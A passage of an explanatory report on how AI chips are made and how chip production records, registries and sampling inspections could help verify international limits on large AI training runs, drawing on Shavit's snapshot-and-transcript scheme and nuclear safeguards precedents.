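# What Chip Production Data Can and Cannot Reveal About AI Training Runs

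## How AI chips are made and what a training run needs

An AI chip is a processor that companies install in data centers to train or run large AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI (last updated in November 2026). Because a few firms make nearly all AI chips and the largest AI models have each needed thousands of them, people who draft international agreements on AI look to the chip industry for evidence of who could be building which models.

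Upstream data are records or estimates from chip production, up to the point where a finished AI chip leaves the packaging and test plant. They can cover machines, wafers, memory and completed processors. But a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, can know how many AI chips it made last month without knowing what any of them computes. Chips used to run a chatbot and chips used to train its successor may be indistinguishable and come off the same production line in the same week.

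### From lithography tool to data center

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and pay foundries to manufacture them. Designing a chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The designer then sends the foundry files that describe the chip's physical layout, and mask makers turn those files into photomasks, which work roughly like stencils.

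A foundry needs an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to print the finest patterns on a modern chip. These machines can weigh 165 tons, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, so they are the tightest bottleneck in the chip supply chain.

A chip plant starts with a wafer, a blank disc of silicon typically 300 mm across. Each wafer that enters production is called a wafer start, and plants state their capacity in wafers per month. The plant coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, develops the coating and etches away the material left uncovered. It repeats these steps for each layer, building first the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The full process has hundreds of steps and is almost entirely automated. Epoch AI estimates that one foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the advanced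 wafers that AI chips need. The main exception among AI chips is Huawei's Ascend series, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain for these chips after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

A finished wafer carries many copies of the same pattern. A saw cuts it into individual pieces, called dies, and testers discard the ones that do not work. The share that works is the yield. Chipmakers guard this number, but converting a count of wafer starts into a count of chips requires knowing both the die size and the yield.

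A processor die needs very fast memory beside it to be useful for large models. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory dies stacked on top of one another, with vertical connections running through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. HBM is also the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American designs by the end of 2025.

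Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that holds dense, short wiring between them. An Nvidia H100 package has one large processor die and six HBM stacks, though most versions ship with only five of the stacks switched on. An outsider needs details like these to estimate the number of chips from the amount of memory. TSMC still does most CoWoS packaging itself, but advanced packaging is slightly less concentrated than it was. Wang (2026), covering the company's July earnings conference in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that outside packaging firms were adding capacity and that Intel was competing with its own method, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a large interposer.

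The packaged chip goes through a final functional test and a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. If it passes, it is a finished AI chip. Upstream data cover production only up to this point. Epoch AI's component figures also stop here, leaving out networking switches, cooling, buildings and land.

In its February 2026 annual filing, Nvidia names Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Server makers mount the chips on boards and install the boards in racks. A current Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about what 100 American homes use. Trucks carry the racks to a data center, where technicians connect them to power, cooling and each other.

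Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships (Epoch's component explorer assumes 12) and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A jump in wafer starts in January therefore increases chip shipments around April or May, and the chips start running in data centers later still.

The bottlenecks also differ in how much of their output goes to AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced processor wafers in 2025, since phones, PCs and networking equipment need the same wafers. The same four companies took over 90% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, and Epoch AI's figures for their share of CoWoS packaging range from about 80% to over 90%. Memory and packaging data therefore come much closer to a count of AI chips than wafer data, which mostly reflect the phone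 and computer industry.

### What a training run is

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process with the next batch. A training run is all of this computation for one model.

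Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A 2024 iPad Pro, which can perform some 38 trillion operations a second, would need around 400,000 years to do the same work, even if the model fitted into its memory. A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. The two units differ in the same way as miles and miles per hour, and a treaty that confused them would limit the wrong quantity.

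Training on a single chip would take centuries, so developers split the work among many. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100s, and reportedly used 25,000 of the faster A100s for GPT-4 in 2023. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4. IAPS cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs.

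The H100-equivalent makes different chips comparable by expressing them as the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing speed. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPUs it builds with Google in the third quarter of 2026, which came to 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. Unit shipments had grown by about 65% over the previous quarter, while their total computing speed had doubled because the newer TPUs are more powerful. A count that ignores the model of chip can miss that difference. The H100-equivalent does not measure memory or the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for some kinds of work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

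Links between chips matter for training because each chip handles a share of the examples or a slice of the model, and the chips have to combine their results repeatedly throughout the run. If the connections are slow, expensive processors sit idle. This is why AI chips are packed tightly into racks and connected in a cluster, a group of chips networked so that they can work on one task. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes systems in which hundreds of thousands of GPUs function "as a single giant computer." A hundred thousand H100s scattered among a thousand owners have the same total speed on paper as a hundred thousand in one cluster, but they are far less useful for training a large model.

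A training run does not have to take place in a single building, though. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were each trained across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. In its overview of data centers, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for the next two years because the largest sites were growing fast enough, but it said this was far from certain.

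Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference. The parameters stay fixed during inference, and each request needs only enough chips to hold the model and produce an answer at a tolerable speed, so a large data center can serve many unrelated requests at once. A large training run, by contrast, occupies thousands of chips on one problem for weeks or months. Training and inference still use similar hardware. Nvidia sells one platform for both and presents this as an advantage, which it is for customers, because they can train on a cluster one month and serve users from it the next. Some training also includes a good deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, a grader scores them, and the scores are used to update the parameters.

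Developers also use chips for other work, mainly experiments and trial runs. When Epoch AI examined the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it had to separate their spending on computing for research and development from the cost of their final training runs. A company's chip purchases therefore limit how much training it can do but do not show how much it did.

### Six questions for an inspectorate

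Suppose that an agreement on AI exists and that some body has the job of checking compliance. What would it want to know? UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists among the candidates the total number of AI chips in use, their location, the split of computing between training and inference, and the data that go into training. For an agreement that concerns large training runs, the questions about hardware come down to six:

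1. How many AI chips can the industry make? This is a matter of capacity: machines in place, wafers per month, memory output, packaging lines.
2. How many did it make?
3. Who holds them? The answer may need two names, since many owners rent their chips out.
4. Where do they sit together, and in clusters of what size?
5. What do they compute: a training run, answers for users, experiments, or something unrelated to AI?
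6. When do they compute it, and for how long?

A chip plant's capacity and output are both determined before the chips leave, so inspectors can investigate them on site. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalog of verification methods, the inspectors' tasks include checking that the plant has the capacity its owner claims and that it is not producing or distributing chips without authorization.

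A chip manufacturer has a customer and a delivery address, so the first sale is on record. After that, the chip can change hands, legally or otherwise. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and the width of that range mainly reflects how little is known about chips after the first sale. Renting makes it harder still to know who is using the chips, because the user can change while the chips stay in place. Epoch AI notes that outsiders often do not know for sure who is using a data center's computing power, even after it has been built and its location is public.

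A chip factory can at most record a planned destination for its chips. Their actual location depends on where someone installs them and whether the owner later moves them. What the chips compute, and when, is decided only once they are in the data center, and the operator can change it within an hour by loading different software.

Verification researchers divide the job in much the same way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) separates three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that inspectors have already located and begun monitoring the vast majority of chips before it discusses how the chips are used. Even then, it calls for separate checks to establish whether they are running existing models or training new ones.

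The wording of an agreement's limit determines how many of the six questions inspectors must answer. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a compute threshold, the level above which a treaty's rules apply, can be an amount of computation in FLOP or a processing speed in FLOP/s. To enforce a limit on speed, inspectors need to know who has which chips and how many are installed together. To enforce a limit on the FLOP used in a training run, they also need to know what those chips were doing and for how long.

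## Why proposed AI treaties start from a list of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in July 2026. Seven include a chip registry, a list of individual AI chips with their owners and locations from which inspectors can draw a sample, and six include tracking of chip production. No international registry exists yet, so the case for starting with a list rests on design work and arithmetic. Much of the design work goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a scheme for checking afterwards whether anyone has carried out a forbidden training run. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022.)

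### Snapshots, transcripts and a directory

Shavit assumes that a chip owner will break a limit on training only if it can still appear compliant afterwards. The proposed scheme is meant to prevent violators from appearing compliant, using measures on the chip, in the data center and in the supply chain.

Each chip in a large training run holds an up-to-date piece of the model's weights, or parameters. Shavit would have the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupt the work at random moments and copy that piece into storage as evidence. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash, a short string that identifies the copy, and either locks the hash in the chip's own memory or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The owner keeps the weights but cannot later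 pass off different ones as the originals.

Inspectors cannot interpret a fragment of a model on its own, so Shavit requires developers to keep a training transcript for each run, containing the settings, the training data in order, and full copies of the model saved along the way. When inspectors find a snapshot, the developer has to supply the transcript that leads to it. The inspectors pick a few stretches of the transcript, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and check whether they get roughly the same weights. They do this on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, to keep the data and model secret. If they do get roughly the same weights, they can use the transcript to compare the run's total FLOP and the kind of data it used with the treaty's limits. A developer who refuses to produce a transcript looks guilty, like a company that refuses a financial audit.

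An owner could evade inspection by training on chips that the inspectors do not know about. To prevent this, Shavit proposes a directory that lists each chip's identification number and first owner. Monitors would count wafers at the plant, follow them to the firms that cut and package them, and then follow the chips to their first owners. If wafers or dies disappeared on the way, whoever held them last would be responsible. Once listed, owners would have to report resales and breakages.

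Inspecting one chip is fairly simple. The inspector checks that the serial number matches the one requested, which shows that the owner still has that chip, then reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering. This last check matters because, as Shavit concedes, an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's electronic defenses, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

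### How many chips to check

Inspectors need to find only one chip from each forbidden run. Shavit's formula for the size of the sample uses these quantities:

- H: the limit on a training run, in FLOP
- a: the FLOP that one chip can perform in a day
- C: the number of chips from which the inspectors draw their sample
- T: the length of the run in days
- f: the average number of snapshots that a chip saves per day
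- Tm: the monitoring period, meaning the number of days after the end of a run within which inspectors want to catch it
- p: the probability of catching it
- s: the number of chips to check in each monitoring period

A run of H FLOP that lasts T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a chip drawn at random took part in it with probability H/(aTC). The chip must also have saved a snapshot, which has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The chance q that one check turns up evidence is the product of the two:

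q = [H / (a · T · C)] × (1 − e^(−f·Tm))

All s checks miss with probability (1 − q)^s, and a run of T days passes through T/Tm rounds of checks. The probability of at least one hit therefore reaches p when

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tm / T)

Shavit's worked example assumes 10 million chips in the world, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. The inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. Each chip can perform about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so a run at the limit takes some 38,000 chip-days. Spread over a year, it would occupy only about 105 chips, or one in 95,000. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 105 will have saved one within a month, so the chance q that checking a random chip reveals the run is roughly one in 100,000. A 90% chance of catching the run then takes about 2.3/q checks,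 or 232,000 a year. Shavit supposes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, about four per working day, so the checks would require 232 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The 90% figure applies to runs of at least 2H, twice the nominal limit. A snapshot from before the run passed H doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped the run at that point. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can halve H in the formula, which doubles the number of checks.

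A cheater would gain little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip would go through more rounds of sampling. Shavit finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes things worse for the cheater, since the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. Several owners could also pool a few chips each, so Shavit proposes treating all the owners in the world as one and sampling from the global stock. This is why the example uses 10 million chips rather than one company's holdings.

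The number of checks rises in proportion to the number and speed of the chips, and falls in proportion to the size of the run. Shavit gives these figures for chips with the speed of an H100, again for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
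| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM, Google, 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10^28 | – | – | 58 |

A dash means the stock is too small to complete the run within a year. The third row shows the run from the worked example, which needed three times as many checks because the chips were three times as fast. A run on faster chips needs fewer of them, which makes it easier to hide.

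Ten million chips was more than five times the world's stock in 2022, but the largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025. If all of those were as fast as the chips in the example, the formula would give about 464,000 checks a year. Whether sampling is affordable depends mostly on the training limit, however, and a higher limit would easily offset the growth in chips. With a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's training run, about 9,200 checks a year would be enough. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling proposed in one draft treaty, inspectors would need about 4.6 million checks a year and a staff about 16 times as large as the IAEA's.

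Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated a similar workload from very different assumptions. Baker assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips and a violation that uses 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and calculated that inspectors would need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. By Baker's rough estimate, IAEA inspectors already examine 140,000 items a year, in addition to 25,000 seals. The match with Shavit's 232,000 is partly coincidence, since Baker's stock is 250 times as large and the violation is 100 to 1,000 times as large. Still, both results suggest that governments have previously funded inspections on the scale needed to detect very large runs by sampling.

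### Where production counts come in

The letter C in the formula stands for the chips on the list, and inspectors choose which chips to check from that list. Suppose an owner secretly removes 1,300 listed chips from a data center, enough to complete the run in the worked example within a month. Inspectors who check 19,000 random chips a month have about a 90% chance of asking for at least one of the missing chips in the first month. If the 1,300 chips were never on the list, these checks have no chance of detecting them, however many the inspectors make.

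Inspectors therefore need outside evidence that the list is complete, and chip production data can supply it. If they know how many working chips left the test line, they can check whether the list gained the same number of entries. Shavit thinks monitoring production lines may be a "relatively straightforward" way to establish the world total, since fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable chips in 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts countries keep of their nuclear material, and rates it as feasible in the near term.

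The chip count must not depend on trusting the manufacturer. To catch a plant that under-reports its output, Baker suggests putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, tracking the plant's purchases of materials, and placing permanent monitors at its exits. There is a precedent for monitoring exits. Under Cold War missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent 30 people to live beside the other's missile assembly plants and examine what came out. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared machines inside known plants, and for secret plants. Owners could also report chips as destroyed but keep them, so Baker would have inspectors watch the destruction.

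The count must be more accurate to rule out smaller training runs. In Shavit's example, 1,300 chips out of 10 million could complete the forbidden run in a month, so missing one chip in 8,000 would be enough to hide them. The run would actually need somewhat more chips, because the formula assumes that chips always run at full speed. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 21,000 of the same chips for three months, or one in 470 of the total, so production records have a much better chance of ruling out a hidden run of that size.

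Even a perfect count does not show what the listed chips did, which Avellar and Grunewald (2026) treat as a separate matter for verification in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. In Shavit's scheme, only the snapshots and transcripts provide evidence about the work, and the production count supports them indirectly by showing that the inspectors sampled from the right population. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out that the value of a check on use depends on how much of the total chip stock the monitoring covers.

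Nuclear inspectors have checked the material on their lists well but neglected what was missing from them. Most countries without nuclear weapons have signed agreements under which they declare their nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the accounts. The agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. The system has worked by this measure, as Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity from a site under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while the agreements were in force, and the IAEA's routine checks did not reveal them. Iraq ran part of its weapons program in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and the world learned how far the program had got only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

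Governments responded with the Additional Protocols, which allow the IAEA to investigate suspicions at almost any location in a country that has accepted one. The IAEA still rarely finds undeclared facilities by itself. Baker counts four countries where it investigated what turned out to be such facilities, and in three it acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

Nuclear material gives off radiation and leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth, whereas a stolen chip looks like any other computer part. But chips could be easier to count at the source. The IAEA's standard accounts do not cover uranium mines and mills, so the agency has no complete count of what enters the system. For chips, a few plants could provide that count. An agreement on chips would have to rely more on production records than nuclear agreements ever have, because chips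 missing from the records would be much harder to find than nuclear material.

### Chips or data centers

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should mainly track chips, even though data centers look like the easier target because buildings stay in one place.

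Proposed AI treaties start from a list of chips partly because their drafters doubt that inspectors could reliably find every data center that matters. A forbidden run on 100,000 chips could be split across 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government set on cheating could afford it. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centers in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A navy could also power a site with the reactors it builds for ships, many of which produce tens of megawatts or more. However, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that a distributed run takes more chips in total than a single cluster would, which makes a registry that covers most chips hard to get around in this way.

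Scher and Thiergart also point out that most data centers have little to do with AI. Over 80% of the industry's power went to other work in 2024. A treaty that required the inspection of every medium-sized data center would send foreign inspectors into buildings that run a government's classified networks, just to check for AI chips. The chip supply chain is also narrow, with fewer than 20 plants at the time, while anyone with a building and a power line can open a data center. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, repeats the recommendation.

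The supply chain argument is strong for chips that plants have yet to make, but it doesn't apply to the millions already sold. For those, Scher and Thiergart propose that countries first declare the data centers that house AI chips. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and check a random sample. The first version of any chip registry would therefore come largely from data centers. Scher and Thiergart eventually want to monitor both the supply chain and data centers, and they acknowledge that searching for data centers may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

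### Whether only old chips would remain to be found

Koopmanschap and Barten separate three tasks: policing monitored chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute threshold falls, because smaller clusters are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. But they argue that if tracking new chips succeeds, inspectors need to search only once, when a country enters the agreement, since no further chips can reach hidden sites after that.

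*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that if a cheater split a run of 10^25 FLOP between hidden clusters of 16 chips, inspectors would need to make about 24,000 site inspections a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. That assumes they know the size of the clusters and never overlook one they visit. If they overlook half, the number doubles to 48,000, well above the roughly 30,000 inspections that the American workplace safety agency makes each year. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it falls to about 2,600, or 5,300 if they overlook half. Visiting a building also takes much longer than checking the serial number and seals of a chip on a list.

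The claim that tracking new chips turns this into a one-time effort is partly true by definition, because Koopmanschap and Barten count the tracking as successful only if all new chips above the threshold end up in monitored facilities. They would follow every chip from fabrication to installation, forbid transfers to anyone outside the agreement, and halt production at any plant that inspectors cannot track. They assess only whether this is technically possible and set aside law, commerce and sovereignty, but halting production at an untracked plant is a political act. If China stayed outside the agreement, Huawei's separate manufacturing chain would keep supplying new chips to unmonitored sites.

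Even if every country with a chip plant joins, stockpiled parts are a bigger threat to the claim than theft from monitored data centers, where random checks catch missing chips quickly. A company could hold a stock of dies and memory when the agreement begins, then secretly package them into unlisted chips. Shavit warns that the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the ones that make them. An inventory at entry would therefore need to include dies and HBM stacks as well as finished chips.

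A falling threshold is the most serious difficulty. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, each year needing about a third as much as the year before, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. If a treaty lowers its limit to match, it will cover clusters that were too small to declare when a country joined, and inspectors will have to search again for smaller sites. They will also have to search again if developers learn to train large models on gaming GPUs, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. Lowering the limit to a third of its previous level each year would also triple the number of checks in Shavit's sampling each year, even if nobody made another chip.

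Shavit expects older chips to matter less over time as faster ones replace them. That is reasonable for competition at the frontier, but a limit in FLOP is an absolute amount. A hidden cluster that can exceed it today will still be able to in five years if its chips keep working. If the treaty also stops the production of new chips, the old ones will keep their share of total computing power.

Tracking new chips keeps the number of hidden ones from growing. But the search for hidden chips can end when a treaty takes effect only if the limit and the definition of an AI chip stay fixed. This is a good argument for beginning early, because every untracked sale before a treaty adds to what inspectors must later find. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify stockpiles of AI chips now and to limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large cloud companies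 instead.

### What nobody has tried

The registry is the least speculative part of these designs. Scher and Thiergart judged that governments could set one up in less than a year, but that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first.

Shavit's scheme needs chips that record snapshots and resist tampering by a government. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the security features this requires. MIRI notes that current protections are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key, the secret code with which it proves its identity, and using it to fake the chip's location. Verifying the training transcripts is also a research problem. Computer scientists had proposed methods for proving that a given training process produced a given model, but others soon found ways to fool those methods.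 Shavit's scheme needs something harder, because the cheater knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more computing power on the forgery than on the original run.

Even with better security, the guarantee would have another gap. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the firmware to detect whether a chip is training a model. Until someone finds one, a share of chips has to remain exempt from recording snapshots. Even if the list of chips is complete, the guarantee then covers only those whose owners agree to have them monitored.

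Some pieces have been demonstrated. A Lawfare article describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic in which the parties could inspect each other's code. The hardware firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system for repeating computations. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents a design that could work with existing chips, but its author wants critics to attack it on paper before anyone does so in a laboratory. About 40 people attended a workshop on verifying AI treaties that Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls the first of its kind.

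Shavit reaches the total of 232 inspectors by assuming that each does 1,000 checks a year, but gives no trial or measurement to support that figure. Recruiting the inspectors might also be difficult. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, puts the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI. Someone on an inspector's salary can learn to compare serial numbers and examine seals, but spotting a forged training transcript probably requires one of those engineers.

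## What toolmakers, foundries, memory makers and packaging firms can count

The production count that Shavit's inspectors need would have to come from the books of four kinds of firm: the toolmakers that equip chip plants, the foundries that make processor dies, the memory makers, and the firms that package and test finished chips. Analysts without access to these books can only estimate the figures. Inspectors with the right to read them would get far more exact numbers, but each firm's records cover only its own stage of production, and sometimes only part of it.

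### Toolmakers

ASML sold 300 new lithography machines and 27 used ones in 2025, down from 380 and 38 in 2024. ASML (2026) published these totals on January 28, four weeks after the year ended. The totals combine EUV machines with older types that print coarser patterns, but ASML knows the model and buyer of each machine, and its engineers install and service machines in customers' plants. Sales records also give the earliest warning of new capacity, because a plant needs its machines before it can make chips.

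To turn a number of machines into a number of wafers, an inspector also has to know how fast the machines work, how much of the time they run, and how often each wafer passes through them. Every chip layer printed with EUV takes at least one exposure. The most that a plant can make is therefore:

wafers per month = (machines × wafers per hour × hours per month × uptime) / exposures per wafer

ASML's NXE:3800E, the model that made up most of its sales of standard EUV machines in 2025, can process 220 wafers an hour, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* of the company's call on its 2025 results. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant runs ten of these machines 80% of the time and that each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. Each machine can then make about 127,000 exposures in a 720-hour month. Together, the ten can make 1.27 million, enough for at most about 63,000 wafers.

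The ceiling depends heavily on the two assumptions. It drops to 44,000 wafers with 70% uptime and 25 exposures per wafer, and rises to 95,000 with 90% uptime and 15 exposures. The number of exposures depends on the manufacturing process and the chip's design, which the foundry knows better than ASML does. Machine speed can also change. ASML reports that it upgraded a significant number of EUV machines in customers' plants during 2025. If an upgrade took all ten machines in the example from 160 wafers an hour, the figure before ASML's latest improvements, to 220, the ceiling would rise from 46,000 wafers to 63,000 without any new machines. ASML would know about the upgrade, but someone counting deliveries would miss it.

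The plant may produce fewer wafers than this ceiling if orders are weak or another step in the plant is slower than lithography. ASML's records of the ten machines would also be the same whichever chips the plant made. If all 63,000 wafers carried AI processors and each yielded 50 good dies, the plant would make about 3.2 million AI dies a month. If AI processors took only 12% of the wafers, their share of the industry's advanced wafers in 2025, it would make about 380,000.

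ASML learns something about how much customers use its machines. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes part of a 26% rise in the company's service and upgrade sales to heavier use by certain customers. ASML also knows that customers processed more than 400,000 wafers in 2025 on its High-NA machines, a newer EUV type that prints finer patterns, as Asianet Newsable reports. With a wafer count from each machine, inspectors would no longer have to guess the uptime. But a count of exposures would not show which chips were being made, because the pattern in each exposure comes from the foundry's mask.

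A ceiling is most useful for testing what a foundry declares. If the plant in the example reports 20,000 wafers a month, inspectors have good reason to ask what its machines do the rest of the time. This test works only if ASML's records include all the plant's machines. Chinese customers bought 33% of the systems ASML sold in 2025, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, so the company knows a good deal about Chinese plants. But its records do not include machines Chinese toolmakers build, and it may not hear of every used machine that one plant sells to another.

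### Foundries

A foundry schedules and bills its work by the wafer, so it knows how many wafers it has started and finished for each customer and design. TSMC (2026) reports that it made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 process technologies. Foundries record each wafer start months before the finished chip ships.

The foundry also holds the chip's full layout, but the US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, found that this is not enough to know how powerful the chip is. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, gives three reasons.

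A customer's contract can forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file. Even if the contract allows analysis, the foundry may struggle to work out the chip's performance from the layout. The die may also be only part of the final product. Under US guidance before 2025, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A customer could order dies with 49 billion transistors each and pay another firm to package two of them together with memory. The finished chip would have 98 billion transistors, more than an H100's 80 billion, but the foundry would see only an order for dies below the threshold.

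The agency therefore chose measures that a customer can't easily misstate. The foundry knows which generation of its manufacturing process it used, and it can multiply the area of the die by the number of transistors that process fits into a square millimeter. At 100 million per square millimeter, a die of 600 square millimeters counts as 60 billion transistors, whatever the customer says it is for. The measure is crude because a large die can do many things besides AI.

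Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, foundries must presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometer or finer process is a restricted AI chip. They can set the presumption aside if a designer trusted by the US government vouches for the chip. They can also set it aside if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry or an approved packaging firm packaged it and attests to the count. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas write in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that before the rule, foundries had substantial trouble detecting customers who misstated a chip's performance.

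The rule also shows that governments can ask for production records and expect to get them. Within about a month of the end of each quarter, foundries must report the designer, product name and quantity of the AI chips they sold. An inspectorate would want almost exactly this report, but it leaves out the most important customers. It covers only "authorized" designers, which have met some basic conditions but have not yet been fully vetted. The 33 companies that the agency approved at the start, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, are exempt. This makes sense for export controls, because the US government wanted to watch unfamiliar customers, but a treaty body that wanted a world total would have to start with the exempt companies.

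The reports will probably cover even fewer chips over time, because a foundry can stop reporting on a designer once the Bureau of Industry and Security approves that designer. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval. There is also some doubt about whether the rule still binds foundries. Its worldwide license requirement first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export limits. The bureau said in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, but according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, it had not formally done so by mid-2026. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked the bureau in August to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to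 follow it.

Foundries know least about the end user. TSMC told investors in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products and for what, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025). TSMC was explaining a legal risk to its shareholders, and it has an interest in sounding helpless. But the annual report came out months after investigators had traced TSMC dies to Huawei through another firm's orders. Nothing in the production process would have revealed the true buyer, because wafers go through the same steps whether the customer is honest or a front company.

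### Memory makers and packaging plants

Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so the three main memory makers, unlike a foundry, don't have to separate AI chips from phone chips. Each can count the stacks it made, by generation and capacity, and knows who bought them.

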